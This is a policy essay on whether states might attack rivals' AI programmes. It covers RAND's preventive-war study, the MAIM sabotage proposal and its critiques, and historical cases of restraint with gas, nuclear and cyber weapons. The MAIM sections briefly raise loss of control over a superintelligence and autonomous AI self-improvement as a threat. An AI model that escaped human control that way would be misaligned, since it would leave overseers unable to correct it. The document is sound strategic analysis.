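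Under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, the State Department planner Robert Johnson advised against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power very little, because the American arsenal was so much larger and China would probably act cautiously. He also argued that an unprovoked attack would do political damage to the United States and that China could rebuild. In September 1964 the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation at that time. They left open the possibility of striking the nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

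The decision fits the theory, since the planner expected a small shift in power and a high cost. But it would have been hard to predict from the theory, because Kennedy had expected a much larger shift from the same programme. Leaders have to guess at the fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and two administrations of the same party guessed differently within about a year.

American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but fallout from the test showed that it contained uranium. A raid on the plants that worried the Americans most might have left the uranium for that bomb untouched.

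### RAND's study of AGI and preventive war

The fullest application of these ideas to AI comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They asked whether states might go to war to win the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Their framework has four variables:

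- the nature of the expected shift in the balance of power, such as its size and speed
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including a future in which it makes extreme demands without fighting

The two-period case includes the first three and assumes the worst on the fourth, because A always exploits its strength. If A might instead let B keep half of the second prize, peace could be worth up to 1.5 to B, and B would attack only if it saw more than a one in five chance that A would take everything. If war reduced B's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.2, that threshold would be three in five. When an attacker expects to lose little by fighting, even a rival with a fairly good reputation for restraint is at risk of attack.

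Burdette and Demelash find the danger of preventive attack greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect change to come quickly and the first state's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 430* (2025) that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states can expect to catch up and have less reason to attack. He also warns that people who advise governments on how powerful AI may become could make officials more willing to use force.

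Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. One reason to agree is that several conditions have to hold at once. If each of the four variables independently had a 40 per cent chance of favouring an attack, all four would do so less than 3 per cent of the time. The variables are probably not independent, because a leader who expects AGI to be decisive may also be more inclined to think that the rival will use it to dominate. The true chance could therefore be a good deal higher and still be low.

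### Would the leader attack before the laggard?

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is surprising because the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. If only its rival gets AGI, it may lose its independence. A state that already has AGI loses only its monopoly when a second state catches up, and it may find equality tolerable.

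The commitment problem applies to both the laggard and the monopolist. Before anyone has AGI, the laggard expects to decline. Once a state has AGI, it expects to decline too, because its monopoly will not last if others can copy the technology. The monopolist has some advantages as an attacker. It knows that AGI is possible and what it can do, whereas the laggard has to act on a forecast. It may also be able to use AGI to plan and carry out the attack.

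Whether these advantages outweigh the monopolist's smaller stakes depends on the probabilities and losses involved. Suppose the laggard sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival will pull decisively ahead, and attacking would halve that chance. If falling behind means a loss of 0.6, the attack is worth 0.12, before subtracting what the laggard would lose by attacking. The monopolist knows that AGI works, so it sees a 90 per cent chance that its rival will catch up, and attacking would also halve that chance. If the end of its monopoly means a loss of 0.3, its attack is worth 0.135, slightly more than the laggard's. But if that loss is only 0.2, its attack is worth 0.09, and the laggard has more reason to attack.

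The nuclear record gives Burdette and Demelash some support. States that already had nuclear weapons carried out the best-known peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities. Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Egypt, by contrast, faced the prospect of an Israeli nuclear monopoly and flew reconnaissance over Israel's Dimona reactor in May 1967, but did not bomb it.

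However, the attackers were also much stronger than their targets, so they risked little by attacking. When the target could do serious damage in return, the nuclear states held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, although some Americans urged it to, and it did not attack China in 1964. Osirak is a poor precedent for a country with an AGI monopoly that is considering an attack on China or the United States today, because both have nuclear weapons.

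Evidence from a strategy game points the other way. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has run since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives during the development of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. This does not show that laggards attack more often than leaders, and players face no real consequences for attacking. Still, it suggests that people who feel they are losing sometimes attack without being certain.

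RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for exploring when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme. Either country might attack to protect a lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first, so the game covers both motives that Burdette and Demelash compare. It also explores how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what calms or destabilises the competition. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they do not yet establish which motive is stronger.

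Two governments could also each think the other was about to pull ahead, and both would then see themselves as the declining state. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger warns of misunderstandings and of fears that states create for themselves.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sets out three ways to avert attacks: denial, punishment and reassurance. Each changes a different part of the attacker's calculation. Suppose B is considering a covert raid on A's AI programme that would lower A's chance of pulling ahead by 50 percentage points. B would lose 0.6 by falling behind, so the raid would reduce its expected loss by 0.3. Subtracting the 0.1 that B would lose by carrying out the raid leaves a net gain of 0.2.

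Denial makes the raid less effective. If A spreads its work over many protected sites, so that the raid lowers A's chance of success by only 10 percentage points, the raid is worth 0.06, which is no longer enough to justify launching it. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for this reason, in case progress towards AGI depends on very large computing sites.

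Concealment is also a form of denial, because B cannot bomb a site it does not know about. But hidden sites bring back the uncertainty that tempts states to attack on suspicion. Building protection carries a risk too, because B may strike before the work is finished. A would therefore do better to harden its existing data centres before it is close to a breakthrough that would frighten B.

The prospect of retaliation makes attacking less attractive to B. If retaliation would reduce B's payoff by 1, B is deterred when it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that A will identify it and retaliate. B may expect a covert raid to keep the chance below that. Even if A identified B, it might not want to risk a nuclear war over a damaged data centre, and B might count on that. B would find a threat of limited retaliation, such as sabotage of its own programme, easier to believe. Some strategists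 would make such threats a standing policy.

Reassurance reduces what B expects to lose by falling behind. If B came to expect a loss of 0.15 instead of 0.6, the raid would be worth only 0.075, less than B would lose by carrying it out. By being open, A can show B that its programme is less advanced or less military than B feared, but this does not remove the commitment problem if A is in fact about to pull ahead. A's promise to behave well later would be no easier to enforce than its promise of half the second prize.

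Sharing technology can help prevent an attack because it leaves B stronger later than it would otherwise be. In the two-period case, suppose A shared enough AI that B's chance of winning a war fell from 0.8 to only 0.65, instead of to 0.1. B could then expect up to 1.45 from peace, slightly more than the 1.4 it would get from war. Even if A had to give B that much, it would keep 0.55, more than the 0.2 it would get from war. But A would be arming its rival to prevent an attack that might never come, and it could not take the technology back if B used it to get ahead.

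## Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Some strategists hope the threat of preventive attack can keep the peace. If every state expected its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, no state would have much reason to make one. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed such a system in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

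They reason that a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival controls it. If the rival controls it, the rival can dominate them, and if the rival loses control, the AI may harm everyone. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask readers to imagine that Beijing has taken the lead and is close to AI that improves itself. Later writers usually make China the saboteur, because the United States is ahead. Oscar Delaney of IAPS adds that Russia may have an even stronger motive for sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

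### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects whatever anyone advises. It also recommends that they organise the threat of sabotage so that it restrains everyone and they rarely have to carry it out. The prediction and the recommendation could each be right without the other. States might start sabotaging each other and end up at war, or a system of threats might be the safest arrangement and still never come about.

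The threats form an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage, then covertly sabotages its rival's training runs, then openly launches cyberattacks on data centres. If that fails, it can fire missiles at the data centres or their power supply, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees two advantages in escalating by steps. The target has a chance to back down, and an attacker unsure what will work can try milder measures first.

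*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures to keep the system stable. Governments would discuss their red lines, the thresholds that trigger sabotage, and accept inspections of data centres. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, since under MAIM this may provoke an attack. The original proposal adds that states should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. The limit on hardening conflicts with the advice of Burdette and Demelash, and of Frelinger and Mueller, who want AI industries to be hard to disrupt so that rivals are less tempted to attack.

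Whether MAIM is good policy depends partly on how hard it is to build superintelligence safely. Delaney compares a joint slowdown under threat of sabotage with an American race that China does not resist. Suppose an American planner values a safe future led by the United States at 1, a safe future shared with China at 0.8, and both nuclear war and loss of control at 0. If a hurried project has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, the race is worth 0.6. If a slowdown raises that chance to 90 per cent, it is worth 0.72 without a war. The planner should then prefer the slowdown unless the threats bring more than a one in six chance of nuclear war. But if the hurried project has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the race is worth 0.8 and is better even if the threats carry no risk. This comparison leaves out the chance that the race itself causes a war, and including it would favour the slowdown.

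### The chain of premises

The prediction that MAIM will prevent a race depends on several claims:

- A state will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
- It can detect the bid in time.
- It can disable the project at a bearable cost.
- The rival believes the threat.
- The rival therefore does not make the bid.

Delaney condenses the argument into three claims. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

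The same numbers imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States continues anyway. Much of the danger lies in this outcome, because China would then have to give up or attack harder. The 25 per cent includes cases in which China actually attacks, so it is not the chance that threats alone will work.

### Would a rival's superintelligence threaten survival?

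In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. Progress may be gradual enough that nobody gets far ahead, China could steal the leading model, and nuclear forces might survive any AI-enabled attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Even where AI makes a discovery quickly, people may need years to test it and manufacture something useful from it.

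Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow suddenly during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. They point out that leading AI companies are planning for this, and argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Their reply is a reasonable account of what a cautious government might fear, but it does not show that the leader could escape nuclear retaliation.

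That objection applies less to the fear of losing control, because an uncontrolled superintelligence could be dangerous even if every nuclear arsenal still worked. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to worry about it. But a government with this fear should worry about its own project too. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

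Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. That suggests states would take the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but a president who thinks superintelligence is fiction will not approve a missile strike to prevent it.

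### Can a state detect the bid in time?

Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed case for doubt in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed for much less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

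A state watching a rival's AI work may miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and prepares to attack, when China only wants to offer cloud computing across the country. Watching more laboratories makes a false alarm more likely. If State B watches five, and each year has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the work at each one, its chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent in a year and 54 per cent over three years.

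The spying that lets B judge whether A is close to superintelligence may also let B steal what it needs to build its own. A may respond with more secrecy, or with false information that makes its programme look less advanced. Either response is sensible for A, but leaves B less certain how close A is.

Abecassis points out that developers often cannot predict what their own next model will do, and that they can greatly extend its abilities after training. A foreign government has to judge the same model from outside. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular. Before a state can carry out the threat, it needs to know that its rival has crossed a red line, and it wants inspections because it cannot tell whether this has happened.

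Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer for the present. They think security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can learn a great deal without inspections. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Suppose B needs two months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it and one to decide what to do. If the recursion takes a year, B still has eight months to act, but if it takes three months, it will finish before B has decided.

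They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney notes that Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, yet the possibility restrains it. But everyone would know that a blackout had happened or that an aircraft had crossed a border, whereas with AI the two governments might disagree about whether A had done anything unusual.

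### Can sabotage stop the project?

Attacks on a training run may achieve little because developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. Attacks on hardware have to reach many kinds of equipment run by different organisations, and operators can shut down the remaining equipment once they notice the damage. Abecassis reports that in two sets of tabletop exercises, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

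Slower progress on both sides gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it does not end the race. If A is six months ahead and sabotage cuts each side's pace by 30 per cent, B needs about 8.6 months to reach A's present position, so the lead that B feared has grown in calendar time.

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to damage. Leading AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and it relies on fragile supply chains. Defending all this would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive. OpenAI's newest models also succeeded against AISI's hardened network, which suggests that cyberattacks may become cheaper. However, the laboratories that build such models can use them first to repair their own systems.

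Better protection of AI projects could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if these projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. A worried state would then have to choose between doing nothing and openly attacking a nuclear power.

Even a threat of effective sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, argued in a 2025 commentary that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might as well keep going. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to state A, stopping is worth 0, and state B has an 80 per cent chance of wrecking A's project. Continuing is still worth 0.2 × 10, or 2, to A. To deter A, B must threaten to make it lose more than 2.5 in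 addition to the programme if the project fails, because 0.8 × 2.5 is 2. B would then be threatening to punish A as well as to stop it, which Abecassis considers far more likely to escalate.

B could also make stopping more attractive by offering to halt its own project. If A valued a joint halt at 3, it would do better to accept than to make a bid worth 2. The RAND argument is strongest when the threatening state offers nothing in return.

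Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing every bid. A determined rival would have to spend money on protection, and threats aimed at recursion could push it towards less dangerous research methods. They add that a rival that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. This conclusion seems hasty, because a state that feared sabotage but had no plan to dominate anyone would also want to protect its data centres.

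### Would the rival believe the threat?

A state that commits sabotage also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. So China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

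Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a state might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat of sabotage may therefore become credible only late in the race, when the state making it has the least time to act.

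An escalation ladder can make a threat of sabotage more believable. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American officials might take another for a bluff. A small act of sabotage would be harder to dismiss and would still leave time to negotiate. Public opinion is another obstacle, because most people regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments recognise the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But opinion would have to change before the crisis for the threat to deter anyone.

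Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that if both sides did come to believe in MAIM, they could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that adopts MAIM also has to prepare attacks and keep them ready, which gives its rival another reason to fear it.

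### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts earlier, to stop a rival from gaining the ability to dominate it.

| | Nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | Signs of a bid for superintelligence |
| What it can achieve | Punishment, after the harm | Prevention or delay of the harm |
| Must the state know who attacked? | Yes | No, it only needs to find the project |
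| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |
| Can a state carry out part of the threat? | Only at great risk of all-out war | Yes, from a spoiled training run upwards |

In one respect, a threat to sabotage a rival's project is more believable than a threat to retaliate after an attack. Once missiles have destroyed a country's cities, retaliation cannot bring them back, so its leaders may see no point in it. A state that sabotages a project early can still save itself. But it has to act on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, it has attacked a rival that was not threatening it.

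Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They compare it instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. The comparison shows how such a threat works, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed relatively stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first.

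Arnold worries that this readiness could set off the reciprocal fear Schelling described, in which each state attacks because it expects the other to. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests why the danger may be smaller. Wrecking a rival's AI project does not generally stop the rival from wrecking yours, so a state gains less protection from acting first than Schelling's householder gains from shooting the burglar. Acting first would offer more protection if the project supplied the rival's best cyber weapons.

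### Is the line easier to draw in 2026?

In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja distinguished recursion from the AI-assisted research that companies were already doing, but the distinction has become harder to apply. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving itself. If AI takes over a little more of the work every month, a pattern strategists call salami slicing, a company can approach full automation without any single step that would justify an attack.

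A red line at full automation also leaves little room for error. If AI did its share of a laboratory's research almost instantly while people did the rest at the old pace, research would run at twice its old speed when AI did half the work, and at 2.5 times when it did 60 per cent. Going from 90 to 95 per cent would double the speed from 10 times to 20, and at 99 per cent it would reach 100. Experiments that need a lot of computing time would reduce these speeds, but a small change in AI's share of the work, which outsiders cannot measure, could still matter enormously. A line at 50 per cent would give more warning, but a company might cross it just by adopting better programming tools.

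If progress is gradual and no single advance gives either side an absolute advantage, as Mazarr expects, neither has much reason to attack, and the lack of a clear line matters less. Gradual progress that suddenly accelerates is dangerous, because a government used to small steps might not recognise the change until late.

Delaney wrote in December 2025 that computing was still concentrated enough to offer targets for sabotage. A saboteur would lose that advantage if training were spread over many sites or hidden. Several American companies are already close to the frontier, so stopping one is not enough.

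Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the amount of computing power in one place. This line would be clearer, foreign governments could more easily see when a state crossed it, and sabotage would have a better chance of preventing progress instead of delaying it. But governments might be less willing to accept it, because they would have to wait longer for some of AI's other benefits. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability, as DeepSeek's R1 shows.

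Neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM when Mazarr proposed an alternative to it, some time after September 2025. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest, in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump was still promising in September 2026 to keep the American lead over China "and all others". Either government could be preparing sabotage in secret, but a threat gives a rival no reason to slow down if the rival doesn't know about it, just as Iraq's hidden missiles could not restrain its enemies in 1991.

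## Do leaders hold back when they could strike first?

MAIM rests on the fear that a state with an overwhelming lead in AI would use it to dominate everyone else. Several governments have had a weapon their enemies could not match. Some used it within weeks, while others kept it for years without using it. A lead in AI would remove some but not all of the second group's reasons for holding back.

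### Four reasons not to use a weapon

Suppose State A could black out State B but does not. A may expect to gain little from a blackout, or it may fear B's retaliation. Its forces may not be ready, for instance because nobody has tested the weapon. Its leaders may also be following a norm (a shared rule about acceptable conduct) against such attacks, either because they believe in it or because they expect allies and voters to punish them for breaking it.

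One calculation can combine these reasons. Suppose a successful attack is worth 20 to A, and the untested weapon has a 50 per cent chance of working. There is a 10 per cent chance that B will retaliate, in which case A loses 1,000, and A loses 5 by breaking the norm. Attacking is then worth 10 − 100 − 5, or −95, and A would hold back even without the norm. Now suppose better AI raises the chance of success to 90 per cent and cuts the chance of retaliation to 1 per cent. Attacking is worth 18 − 10 − 5, or 3, so A attacks. If A lost 10 instead of 5 by breaking the norm, it would still hold back.

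A large lead in AI would probably make an attack more useful and, after some delay, make the leading state's forces readier. It would remove the fear of retaliation only if that state could escape a nuclear response, which is doubtful. A norm could survive any lead because it does not depend on who is stronger, but there may be no norm against a new weapon. History also provides little evidence of how strong norms are, because states usually had other reasons to hold back as well.

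### Poison gas

Germany made the first large gas attack of the First World War on 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium. It had accepted an 1899 declaration against shells that spread poisonous gas, but claimed that the rule did not apply because its troops released the gas from cylinders. The attack opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but German commanders had treated it as a trial and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. By the time British forces replied with gas five months later, in September, Germany had gained very little from its lead.

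Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any masks. Japan used gas in China from 1937, also against an enemy that had little ability to retaliate in kind.

The main powers in Europe all had poison gas during the Second World War, but none made significant use of it on the battlefield. Moral scruples cannot explain Hitler's restraint, since his government was murdering people with gas in its death camps. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro found that fear of retaliation only partly explains why gas was not used. He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, which governments had also tried to limit between the wars. An enemy could retaliate against all three, yet only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributed the difference to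 military culture. British air commanders believed in bombing and German naval commanders believed in submarines, but most armies thought gas did not suit the way they fought.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), gives more weight to the norm against gas. By 1939 politicians and soldiers saw gas as a special kind of weapon, so using it first would have been a grave political step. He adds that Europeans did not always apply the norm to peoples they considered uncivilised, which helps to explain Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia.

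British leaders considered using gas in the Second World War despite the norm against it. In June 1940 the head of the British army proposed using it against a German landing, even though Britain had promised not to use it first. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany. They advised against them, partly because Germany could retaliate.

German chemists had discovered nerve gases far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but Germany did not recognise its advantage. By the usual account, the industrialist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve gases too, though they did not. A government that does not know it is ahead has less reason to use its lead, and doubt about a rival's secret AI programme could restrain a leading state in the same way.

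### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. It was already at war, and its enemy had no atomic bomb to retaliate with. Its bomber crews had trained for the mission, and no norm against the bomb existed because hardly anyone knew about it. A second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August, and the next day President Truman ordered the military to drop no more without his approval. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. If that is right, some of Truman's restraint came from seeing what the bomb did, and restraint of that kind cannot protect the first victims of a new weapon.

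The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. During that time, Truman had all four reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. The historian David Rosenberg showed in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) how unready American forces were. They had 13 bombs in July 1947 and about 50 a year later, all unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of American officers judged that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill up to 2.7 million people. It did not expect the attack by itself to make Moscow surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe, so the Soviet Union could have retaliated without a bomb of its own.

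Talk of preventive war grew after the monopoly ended. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that such thinking was widespread in the American government during the early 1950s, as officials watched their advantage shrink. In April 1950 NSC-68, a policy paper written for Truman, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by 1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. But the paper rejected preventive war, arguing that a first blow probably would not force Moscow to give in and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

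The years after 1949 are a better test of restraint than the years of the monopoly, because American forces were much readier by then. By 1954 the United States had well over a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 150. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a note to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected preventive war in late 1954. The norm may have influenced that decision, but so may the damage that even a weakened Soviet Union could have done to America's allies.

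It is harder to explain by fear of retaliation why the United States never used the bomb in Korea, since neither North Korea nor China had nuclear weapons. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010) recounts that Truman told reporters on 30 November 1950 that the bomb was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. This was untrue, but Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. American generals also saw few good targets in Korea and wanted to keep their bombs for a possible war in Europe, so practical reasons and allied opposition both favoured restraint.

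### A pattern in eight cases

These cases suggest that leaders use a new weapon early if they are already at war with an enemy that cannot reply in kind, and otherwise hold back. In another case in the table, American planners considered using gas against Japan in 1945, when Japan could have done little in return, but the United States did not use it.

| Weapon and target | War under way? | Could the target reply in kind? | Used? |
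|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Western Front, 1915 | Yes | Not at first | Yes |
| Gas, Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gas, China, from 1937 | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Gas, Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gas, Japan, 1945 | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Atomic bomb, Japan, 1945 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | No | No |
| Atomic bomb, Korea and China, 1950–53 | Yes | No, though their Soviet ally had a few bombs | No |

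Leaders used the weapon in four of the six wars in which the enemy could not easily reply in kind, and in neither of the other two cases. That fits the rule, but eight cases are weak evidence. If the four uses had been spread at random across the eight cases, all four would have landed among those six wars about one time in five. Earlier cases also influenced later ones, since the generals of 1939 remembered the gas of the previous war and Truman remembered Hiroshima.

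Only the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 resembles the situation that many writers on AI fear, in which a state at peace is the only one with a decisive weapon. We can infer little about what a better-prepared government would do from a single case with so many reasons for restraint. History gives more cause for worry about a war that starts for some other reason, such as a conflict over Taiwan, in which one side then acquires a new AI-enabled weapon. If the other side had nuclear weapons, the closest precedent would be poison gas in Europe in the Second World War, where fear of retaliation helped prevent its use.

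### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, although states built about 125,000 warheads in the seven decades after 1945. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, attributes much of this restraint to a norm so strong that leaders hardly treat nuclear weapons as an option. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she examined American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and found that officials increasingly regarded nuclear use as wrong in itself, or as something the rest of the world would not forgive. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot easily explain American restraint towards Vietnam or Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons.

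Survey experiments cast doubt on whether the public shares this view. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about 51 per cent did. Many respondents evidently judged nuclear weapons by how well they worked, but some aversion remained, since almost half rejected the nuclear strike even when it was twice as likely to succeed.

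In a harsher test, Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), asked respondents to imagine that an American invasion of Iran had stalled. Continuing it would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill 2 million. Roughly 60 per cent said they would approve of the attack in each case.

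Critics doubt how much such answers mean. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that these scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. Their experiment instead used statements about nuclear weapons that Donald Trump made before the 2016 election. *Ten Years of Collaboration*, an account of Sagan and Valentino's work from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, notes that Americans' attitudes can shift with the arguments they read in press reports. A president trying to justify an attack and the opposition would both supply many such arguments. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that theoretical flaws in the survey research limit what it can explain about nuclear restraint.

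The surveys can be reconciled with Tannenwald's history because they concern different people. Voters may accept a nuclear attack that no president wants to order. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of 26 wargames and found that the American officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. Public opinion therefore seems a weak barrier to nuclear use, and restraint depends more on the beliefs of a few officials, which a rival cannot easily observe.

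### Restraint in cyberspace

The nuclear taboo does not cover a cyber weapon that blacks out a country, yet states have used cyberattacks less than many people expected. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled a record of cyber incidents between rival states and reported in 2014 that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had engaged in cyber conflict from 2001 to 2011. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen extended the study to 2016. They found few attacks that sought a dramatic or decisive effect, and little sign that one attack led to another.

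States may have avoided large cyberattacks because of a norm, or because such attacks were hard to carry out and achieved little. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three characteristics that have confined most cyber operations to limited, tactical purposes, and expects AI to alter all three to different degrees. If limited usefulness caused most of the restraint, better weapons could end it. A public record also cannot include weapons that states are keeping for a war.

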